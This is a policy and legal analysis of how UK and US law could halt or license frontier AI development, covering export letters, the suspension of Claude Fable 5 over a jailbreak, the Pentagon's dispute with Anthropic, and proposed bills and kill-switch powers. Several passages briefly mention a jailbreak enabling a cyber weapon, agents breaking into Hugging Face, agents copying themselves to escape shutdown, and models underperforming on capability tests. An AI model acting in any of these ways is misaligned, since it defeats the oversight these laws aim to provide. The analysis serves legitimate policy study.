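The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers review, block or unwind a deal in which someone gains control of a company or asset, if the deal creates a risk to national security. Buyers in certain sensitive sectors, including AI, must notify the government and wait for approval. Ministers can freeze a deal while they assess it. A final order must be necessary and proportionate, and it stays in force until ministers change or revoke it.

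Under the Act, assets include source code, algorithms and other valuable information, as well as buildings and machines. In July 2022, ministers stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. The university could continue its own research because the Act covers who gets control of a technology, not whether anyone should develop it.

A laboratory that trains a model with its own staff, money and chips has made no deal for ministers to review. Ministers might be able to intervene if the laboratory were about to buy or lease a large computing cluster, since that could count as gaining control of an asset. But they would have to show that the deal created the risk, and this would be an unusual use of the Act. The Act does not cover deals completed before November 2020, so ministers cannot use it to review Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind,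 Britain's best-known AI laboratory.

Export law has a similar gap. Under the Export Control Act 2002, the government can require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad, and breaking the rules can lead to ten years in prison. Ministers could add the weights of very capable models to the list. Sending them to an overseas customer without a licence would then be a crime, but the developer could still train and run the model in Britain.

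### What a US president could use

A US president cannot order a private company to stop work merely because national security seems to require it. In 1952, President Harry Truman seized steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power to do so. Declaring a national emergency would not by itself give a president that power. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declaration activates powers that Congress has put in other statutes, and the president has to specify which ones he is using.

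The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the best known of these laws, is the basis for most US sanctions. It lets the president block or prohibit a wide range of transactions after declaring an emergency, which lasts a year and which he can renew. But the threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and the transactions must involve property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. An American laboratory training a model in Texas fits neither condition well. A president could point to the laboratory's foreign investors, or to the risk that foreign spies would steal the model, but his real objection would be to the laboratory's own work.

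IEEPA also has an exemption for "informational materials", such as publications, films and artworks, which Congress added so that presidents could not use sanctions to restrict the exchange of ideas. In 2020, two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that an AI model and its outputs may be informational materials.

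The U.S. Supreme Court further narrowed the president's powers under IEEPA in February 2026. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), importers challenged Trump's tariffs under the Act. The Court held that the power to "regulate" importation did not include a power to impose tariffs, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the words Trump relied on "cannot bear such weight", and noted that no earlier president had read the Act that way, according to SCOTUSblog (2026). A president who used IEEPA to stop domestic AI research would probably face both objections. The case was about tariffs, though, and the ruling did not change the ordinary use of sanctions.

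The Defense Production Act of 1950 does apply to domestic companies, but its main purpose is to make them produce things. The president can require a company to accept government orders and put them ahead of other work, and he can allocate materials, services and facilities to national defence. The Act also lets the government demand information from industry, a power Biden used in his October 2023 executive order on AI. The order required companies to report safety test results, training plans and how they protected the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders bill.

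Biden's order required companies to tell the government about a dangerous training run but did not allow the government to forbid it. Trump revoked the order, but this did not change the statute it relied on, the Defense Production Act. A later president could therefore issue a similar order, provided that Congress keeps renewing the relevant parts of the Act, most of which expire periodically.

A president could perhaps use the Act to stop a training run indirectly. He could place a priority order for the laboratory's computing capacity, for example to test the safety of existing models, and so leave no chips free to train the new one. The laboratory would go to court and argue that he was using a law about production to prevent it. It would have a good case if the government had no real use for the computers.

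Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US Patent Office can order an inventor not to disclose an invention if publication would harm national security. Orders last for up to a year and are renewable, and around 6,000 were in force in the early 2020s. The process starts with a patent application, so it does not reach a company that keeps its training methods as trade secrets. An inventor who receives an order can usually keep working on the invention in private.

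Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing the material for them is "Restricted Data" from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government used the Act to get a court order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after others published similar information. The Energy Department could act against a developer whose training data or model contained nuclear weapon designs. Most research that might lead to superintelligence has nothing to do with nuclear weapons, so the Act would not cover it. Legislators would need a new statute to make certain AI research secret from the start in the same way.

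### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government used export law to switch off two frontier models in June 2026. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, in the United States or abroad. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and that far fewer customers had access to it.

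Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it turned off both models for everyone within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The government was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown that the jailbreak could help make a working cyber weapon. He also said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

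Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department can send one without consulting anyone or publishing a rule first. Just Security notes that it had already used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letter to Anthropic, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, although the order applied to foreigners from all countries.

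The main legal dispute is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Handing over a model's weights would probably count as such a release, but an ordinary user receives only the model's answers. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the Commerce Department had treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and had said in 2016 that potential access to technology was not in itself a release.

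The government's best reply is that a foreign company can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained about Chinese laboratories doing this. But with a lot of effort, users can also reconstruct an ordinary program's source code, and the export rules do not treat every sale of a program as a release of its source code. Rozenshtein considers another theory, that particular answers count as controlled technology because they help someone build a cyber weapon. That would support blocking those answers, but it would support blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters did not work. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

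One customer, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June. A week later, eighteen days after the letter, the government lifted the controls. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that it had already let Anthropic bring back Mythos 5 on a limited basis. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments in exchange. Customers began regaining access on 1 July.

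Supporters of a ban can take some encouragement from how quickly this worked, but the letter only stopped people from using finished models. Anthropic kept the weights and could continue training other models. The worldwide effect was partly an accident, because a developer that checked its users' passports could have blocked foreigners and continued to serve Americans. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, so other developers could not tell what would lead it to send them a letter.

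### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Anthropic was already in court over a different power. In late 2025, the Pentagon asked it to let the military use its Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) points out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

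Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no defence contractor could do business with it. The Pentagon relied on two statutes whose slight differences in wording proved very important, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
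| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because of a dispute over contract terms |

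In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had no evidence Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The Pentagon had continued negotiating with the company after calling it a risk. Lin wrote that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

The D.C. Circuit majority decided that Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating the product. The judges did not question Anthropic's good intentions, but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the surrounding words about sabotage and malice showed that Congress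 meant hostile acts. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) warns that the majority's reading could cover any software company that sends out updates or cuts off customers who do not pay.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

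Even if the designation stands, it only removes Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. Anthropic can still train models and sell them to everyone else, and the D.C. Circuit noted that investors reportedly valued the company at more than $900 billion after the exclusion. The government was also pressing for fewer restrictions on AI. A future administration could threaten to designate a developer that refused to delay a dangerous model. A company with large defence contracts might give in, but one that sold mainly to the public could ignore the threat.

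The litigation matters to a government planning a ban mainly because it shows how judges treat security claims. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the problems of supervising military procurement during a conflict. Judges may give similar weight to a minister's warning about a dangerous training run. The California ruling suggests that they will be less willing to accept such a warning if records show that the minister acted out of anger about something else.

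### A dangerous training run

Suppose a minister learns on Monday that a company in her country will begin training an AI system on Friday. The company's safety staff have told her that the system may be able to escape their control. The company owns its chips, needs no new investment and does not plan to send anything abroad.

In Britain, she would first phone the company and ask it to wait. It might well agree, knowing that the government could take harsher action. If it refused, she would turn to the Civil Contingencies Act. The investment and export laws would not help, since there is no deal or export to block.

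Officials could spend Tuesday collecting evidence from the safety staff and the AI Security Institute, while lawyers drafted regulations to forbid the run, let inspectors into the data centre and require the company to keep its records. The regulations could be in force on Wednesday. If she put them before Parliament the same day, both Houses would have to approve them by the end of the following Tuesday. The company would probably ask a judge to suspend them, and the ruling would depend on whether an emergency was about to occur. Staff warnings about this specific system would make the government's case much stronger.

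Parliament could also pass a new Act that week. On Saturday 12 April 2025, it returned from its Easter break and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act so that ministers could take control of British Steel and keep its last blast furnaces running. A similar Act could stop a training run for as long as Parliament liked, with heavier penalties and no need to prove an emergency. The government would need a majority and a draft bill. The emergency regulations would give ministers about a month to prepare the bill.

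Her American counterpart has worse options. The Commerce Secretary could send an "is informed" letter on Monday afternoon, requiring a licence before any foreign employee handled the new model's weights or code. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals, so this could badly disrupt the run. But the company could still start on Friday with citizens and permanent residents, who do not count as foreign under the rules.

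Commerce could try a more aggressive letter. As Just Security describes the law, the department can require a licence for any activity it finds may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department might argue that training a model able to design a pathogen is such an activity. No court has accepted that argument, and it would not apply to a model whose main danger was that nobody could control it.

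The president could demand information under the Defense Production Act and place a priority order for the laboratory's computers. If he declared an emergency under IEEPA, he would have to explain why the threat was foreign. None of these steps would clearly make it illegal to start the run on Friday. He would be relying on the company to back down, or on a judge taking long enough over the case to delay the run.

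A state governor might be able to do more than the president. State governments have general authority over public safety, which the federal government lacks, and in March 2020 governors used emergency powers to close businesses across much of the country. California's emergency law also lets its governor commandeer private property. A governor could probably order a data centre to stop operating for a while, but the company would sue and could move the work to a state with a governor more willing to allow it.

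### What a new statute would add

The example assumes that someone told the minister about the training run. She might not hear about it until it had finished, because the British government has no general right to inspect AI models and the United States dropped its reporting rule in 2025. A law requiring developers to notify the government before large training runs would therefore be useful even without a ban.

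A prohibition would also change what the government has to prove. Under the Civil Contingencies Act, ministers must show that a particular emergency is close, whereas under the British bill prosecutors would have to show that someone was developing a system that met the legal definition. In the United States, the Sanders bill would give the federal government authority over domestic development even when it involved no foreign connection or military contract. Both bills also include prison terms that might worry an executive, while a three-month sentence from a magistrate probably would not.

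Britain, at least, arguably does not need a permanent ban if the warning comes in time and the evidence is clear, because ministers can stop a training run with emergency regulations and Parliament can then pass an Act in a day. The argument is weaker if a company discovers only during training that its system is dangerous, or if ministers hesitate because they would have to persuade Parliament and a judge within a week. A specific power to stop a system would deal with some of these problems without a ban.

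The American cases are also a reason to write the tests carefully. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set proper standards and a defined process if the federal government is going to switch frontier models on and off. Days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had similarly called for the government to be able to block models that independent assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. A statute could require a published standard, a technical assessment and a quick appeal, none of which Anthropic had when it received the letter.

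## Choosing between a ban, a pause, a licence and a power to stop

A legislature that wants clearer rules than those behind the Fable 5 letter first has to decide what kind of law to write. It can ban the development of advanced AI, pause it, require developers to get a licence first, or leave it lawful and give a minister or official the power to stop it.

These instruments differ most when officials do nothing. If a government is slow, short of staff or afraid of being sued, a ban or a pause still makes the work illegal and a licence requirement still blocks any model officials have not approved, but a power to stop lets the work go ahead.

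| | Ban | Pause | Licence | Stop power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers it | Doing the forbidden thing | The law taking effect | A developer wanting to train or release a model | Evidence that a particular system or activity is dangerous |
| Who decides | The legislature, then courts in each case | The legislature, then whoever judges that the condition holds | A regulator | A minister, an agency or a judge |
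| How soon it bites | When the law takes effect | When the law takes effect | Once the regulator has staff and standards, often a year or more | Within hours or days, once the power exists |
| How it ends | Repeal or amendment | The date or condition arrives | Approval, one model at a time | The order expires, or a minister or court lifts it |
| How it tends to fail | Companies dispute the definition or move the work abroad | Officials end it early with weak rules, or never end it | The regulator cannot test properly or approves under pressure | Nobody uses it in time |

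Most of the current bills combine several of these measures. Sanders and Casar's bill has both a ban and a pause, and ControlAI's draft backs its ban with two stop powers.

### The pause in the US bill

The pause in the House version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act covers systems that reach the bill's threshold of 10^25 training operations. The new secretary for AI would adjust that number every year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. The Standard reports that during the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model to some purpose. Companies could apparently keep selling models already on the market.

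The pause would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had made the required safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, describes the condition more loosely, as a regulator that is "up and running" with clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

Neither version includes a date, and new federal agencies can be slow to start. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later, and the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013 because Republican senators objected to the bureau's structure. The AI department would have to recruit scientists who can earn far more at companies, and write rules for a technology that no federal agency has regulated in this way. A pause of two or three years seems more likely than one of a few months.

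The president would have a lot of influence over when the pause ended. A president who disliked it could hire whoever was available, issue minimal rules and declare the department ready, while one who liked it could leave some posts empty, since few agencies are ever fully staffed. Either way, somebody would sue, and a judge would have to decide what full staffing means. The sponsors could reduce this problem by listing conditions a court can check, such as a confirmed secretary, a minimum number of evaluators and a published set of tests.

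The freeze on modifying models could also make existing ones less safe. In June, the government complained that Anthropic would not fix a jailbreak in Fable 5. Developers often fix jailbreaks by training the model further, which the pause, as The Standard describes it, would forbid. An exemption for security fixes would solve this, although it would need tight wording to stop developers from passing off a more capable model as a repaired one.

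### The pause on gain-of-function research

The US government has paused a dangerous kind of research before. The gain-of-function research that worried officials alters a virus so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease. In 2011, two groups of scientists announced that they had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets through the air. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and flu samples, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals by the respiratory route.

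The pause applied to federal money and did not make any experiment illegal. The White House asked researchers who were already doing such work, with or without federal funds, to stop voluntarily. The pause did not cover most tests on naturally occurring strains. The head of a funding agency could also exempt a project that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The National Institutes of Health identified about 20 affected projects and later let roughly half of them continue. Some of these were attempts to adapt the MERS virus to mice, a step scientists needed in order to test vaccines and drugs.

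The government said it would lift the pause once it adopted a new policy on funding this research. That took more than three years. The government commissioned a study of the risks and benefits, an advisory board made recommendations in May 2016, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. The health department adopted a review process in December 2017, and the National Institutes of Health resumed funding the same day.

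The new process worked rather like a licence. Before the government funded research likely to make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous, a committee had to review the proposal. But the funding agencies decided which proposals to send, and the committee saw only a handful in its first few years. The department kept the committee's membership secret. In 2019, journalists revealed that the committee had approved new flu projects from the two groups whose ferret experiments had started the controversy. In May 2025, Trump ordered another funding pause while officials wrote a stricter policy.

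A pause can run for years and still end in a weak rule if the law requires a rule without specifying what it must contain. The exemptions to the pause on virus research probably did more good than harm, because they were few and an agency head had to justify them. AI research would be harder to pause. The virus pause worked as well as it did because the government was paying for most of the research, whereas AI companies spend their own money and would need a legal prohibition to make them stop. Their investors would also keep pushing for the pause to end, with much more influence than a few dozen virologists had.

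### Licensing bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published by the AI news site Transformer, compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws. The proposals differ in what a developer has to do before releasing a model.

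Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime, because a developer would need approval before each release. Independent organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. The administration would dispute this, since Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release. But because of the June letter, developers may well ask officials before releasing a model anyway.

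Two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable if a model did something unintended that harmed a third party. Jacobs also describes civil penalties for violations and "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

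Requiring tests before internal use has an advantage over requiring a licence only from release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face included a model OpenAI had not released, so a rule about releases would not have covered it at the time.

SAFE is also the first of these bills to deal with the speed of development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could instead limit the inputs to development, and could require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

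It isn't obvious how a limit on the growth of capabilities would work. Suppose CAISI ruled that a new model may handle tasks at most twice as long as its predecessor could. CAISI would need a test that measured this reliably, and a company would know the result only after training the model. The company might then have to withhold a finished product, or might be tempted to make the model underperform on the test. Limits on inputs, such as the number of chips a company uses to run AI systems that do research, are cruder, but an inspector can check them beforehand. CAISI could also set no limits, because the draft permits it to set them but doesn't require it to.

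The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as SAFE became law, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed it in June 2027, they would start in December 2028. A regulator needs time to hire people and write standards, but Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, an edited episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, cites evidence that AI could be doing essentially all the work of building its successors as early as the summer of 2027. Even if that guess is a year too early, SAFE's main provisions would take effect too late.

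Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original version in July with Trahan and others. It set requirements for audits, incident reports and risk assessments according to the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would also have prevented states from adding new duties in several of these areas. On 19 November, Trahan published a revision that would let states keep more protective laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it. The revised bill would let the government block dangerous models but has no binding federal safety standards, so officials would find it harder to justify to a judge blocking one model and allowing another.

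An older bill shows how little developers might have to do to meet an approval requirement. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in the U.S. Congress. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for advanced AI. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Anyone who deployed a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

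S. 2938 sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated with the tests could still release a model that did terribly in them. The bill is meant to collect evidence, which the department would use to recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days. Its recommendations could include licensing, and the programme would also develop options for preventing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

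| Bill | Who tests | What a developer must do before release | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MONITOR (Schiff) | Independent organisations | Get government approval | Depends on a regulator strong enough to refuse |
| SAFE (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the company | Meet government safety standards | Most measures wait 18 months |
| FRONTIER, revised (Trahan) | Independent organisations | Undergo evaluation | No binding federal safety standards |
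| S. 2938 (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Energy Department programme | Take part and hand over information | No pass mark |

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says another proposed approval requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", which is limited by a budget of about $10 million a year. The institute thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier laboratories. SAFE is closest to this advice, but it would need far more evaluators than CAISI can afford.

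The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a regulator depends on the companies it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified the aircraft in 2017 after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's employees. Later reviews found that the agency's staff had not fully understood the flight-control software involved in two crashes that killed 346 people. AI evaluators face a harder task in one respect. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that it is getting harder to understand why models act as they do.

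A licence can also apply to the company instead of the model. Representative Pramila Jayapal proposes federal charters for AI companies, modelled on the supervision of national banks. Under her proposal, which is so far only a framework, Congress itself would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more, and each charter would need renewal every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A charter is a reasonable way to check a company's security and management, but renewal every ten years is too infrequent to check its models, which is presumably why Jayapal would also require approval for high-risk systems.

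### Powers to stop a system

Sobel proposed his "kill switch" in March 2026, with support from more than ten MPs, as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill. The bill updates the UK's rules on protecting essential services from cyber attacks and extends them to large data centres. Under the amendment, ministers could use the shutdown power only as a last resort in an AI security or operational emergency, and they would have to report on the emergency's cause. According to ControlAI, the amendment could also have put the first definition of superintelligence into law.

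Peers later proposed similar amendments. According to Mondaq (2026), these would let ministers switch off individual AI systems as well as data centres, or close premises, if there was a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, national security or human life.

The government rejected the idea of a kill switch. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that the UK cannot "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere. This is true, and it is a good reason not to rely on a kill switch alone. But a kill switch would still be useful if a dangerous agent were running in a UK data centre.

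The government could have made a better argument about collateral damage. A large data centre has many customers, and closing it might cut off a hospital or a payment system that had nothing to do with the emergency. Ministers would hesitate to do that, perhaps long enough for an agent to copy itself to another site. Ordering the operator to shut down one system avoids most of the damage, but only if the operator can find every copy.

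ControlAI's draft bill gives the Home Secretary two more precise powers. Under clause 26, she could issue a suspension notice if she reasonably believed that someone had broken the law, was breaking it or was likely to, and that continuing the activity created a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. The notice could require the person to stop an activity or stop using particular systems, equipment or computing capacity. Under clause 29, she could issue an emergency direction even if nobody had broken any rule, provided she believed that an AI system's ability in one of the four precursor skills, such as hacking or manipulating people, had reached or was approaching a level that threatened national security.

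The emergency direction has more safeguards than the suspension notice. It must set out the evidence and can last at most six months. The Home Secretary could renew it for further periods of up to six months, but only after reviewing it and giving Parliament her reasons. She would also have to consider whether something less restrictive would work. A suspension notice must state its grounds and duration, but the draft sets no maximum length and does not require a report to Parliament. Neither clause gives the company a special right of appeal, so it would have to ask for judicial review. Disobeying either order could mean up to two years in prison.

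In the earlier example of a training run due to start on Friday, clause 29 might not apply, because it concerns the abilities of a system that somebody has already developed or is operating. The minister could use it if an earlier version of the same model was already showing dangerous skills. Otherwise she would probably choose clause 26 and argue that the company was likely to commit an offence. Neither power is aimed at data centres in general, so if an agent had escaped onto the servers of an innocent cloud company, Sobel's amendment would be more useful than his bill.

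The US also has an AI Kill Switch Act, a bill (H.R. 9917) that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in July. Under it, the Department of Homeland Security would require large developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Companies would report serious incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

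Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a gap in the bill. It covers only systems that companies offer to third parties, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. The break-in at Hugging Face, which Lieu and Moran were responding to, would probably have fallen outside the bill on both grounds. The fifteen-day deadline for reporting is also long when an agent is loose on the internet.

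A stop power can be so hard to use that it protects developers. In October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress. The draft would let the Commerce Department block a model only if it persuaded a federal judge in Washington that the model could soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or the model escaping its developer's control. Other federal agencies could not suspend models. None of the incidents the companies have disclosed reached those levels of harm, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

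Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this could make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. He has a point, because the draft would presumably rule out anything like the June letter, which needed no judge. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more favourable, calling the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

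Requiring a judge's approval would not necessarily delay an order to stop. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, often for up to 14 days, and then hear both sides. A statute could also let the Commerce Secretary act first and require a judge to confirm the order within a week or two. The high threshold would be a bigger obstacle to using the power, since officials would have to show that mass harm was close while the company still held most of the evidence.

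California may enact a power to stop AI models before Congress does. Governor Gavin Newsom has recommended that the state be able to order a model shut down in an emergency, and that companies build kill switches their own AI systems cannot tamper with. Wiblin notes that the legislature returns on 7 December, that Democrats hold more than two-thirds of both houses, and that the incoming governor has promised to follow through. The plan could still face legal challenges.

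### Whether a ban should be permanent

A permanent ban appeals to people who think a regulator will eventually give in, because it removes the regulator's authority to approve a model. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model will argue that the tests were unfair, that a rival is about to release something similar, and that thousands of jobs depend on approval. The regulator will have to keep refusing, for every model and every year, while a single approval might be irreversible. In June, the government lifted its controls on Fable 5 within eighteen days, in return for security commitments. Those commitments may have been adequate, but outsiders had little way to tell.

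The main difference between Sanders and the companies that also want limits is that he would rule out superintelligence for good. OpenAI has described raising the limits gradually as safety techniques improve, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Each increase would be decided under commercial pressure. Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in January.

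Legislators are open to pressure too. A British government with a firm majority could pass or repeal a ban in a few days, so even a "permanent" UK ban would last only as long as governments supported it. An American ban would last longer, because repeal would need the approval of the House, normally 60 senators and the president.

That durability is also an argument against a ban. Suppose that in 2035 researchers found a convincing way to keep a superintelligent system under control, and that such a system could cure fatal diseases. Forty-one senators could still keep the ban in place. Under a licence, the regulator could consider the new evidence without waiting for Congress.

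Critics also say that a ban removes the reason to develop safety tests. If a company can sell a system once it has proved it safe, it will pay for research into how to prove that, but under a permanent ban it gains nothing from the proof. Under ControlAI's draft, for example, a court deciding whether a developer was reckless must consider any extra precautions the developer took, but precautions designed to manage a superintelligence rather than prevent one do not count.

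The objection is only partly right. Companies would still want tests to show that their models complied with the ban, and those tests would measure many of the same dangerous abilities. But research into controlling systems much more capable than people would lose commercial funding. The world would badly need that research if another country built such a system anyway, so a government that passed a ban should fund it.

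Dario Amodei rejects both a ban and a pause. In a post on 30 November, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not develop it first, the benefits are large and he believes AI can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He does want laws that would slow development. Casar replied that laws are better than blog posts and repeated his call for a ban. Amodei's promise does not bind his competitors or his successor, so even someone who trusted him completely would have reason to want a law.

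A legislature could make a ban easier to correct by requiring a review every few years. It should be careful about adding an expiry date like the one in S. 2938, because people who want superintelligence could then end the ban just by delaying the vote to renew it. A review without an expiry date forces legislators to look at the evidence but keeps the ban in place until they vote to change it. This makes more sense if the mistake they fear cannot be undone.

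### A short bill against automated AI research

Casar has also raised the idea of a short bill that would ban only automated AI research. The bill would not have to define superintelligence or create a new department. It could take effect quickly and would let companies keep selling their existing models. It would also target the development that could leave governments with the least time to react.

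Several people who disagree about a wider ban are already close to this position. Amodei has suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. California's plan would let the state cap the computing power a company uses for AI research done by AI. SAFE would let CAISI set similar limits. These measures would slow development but leave room for a lot of progress. If building each model took no time, Amodei's wait would allow four to six generations a year.

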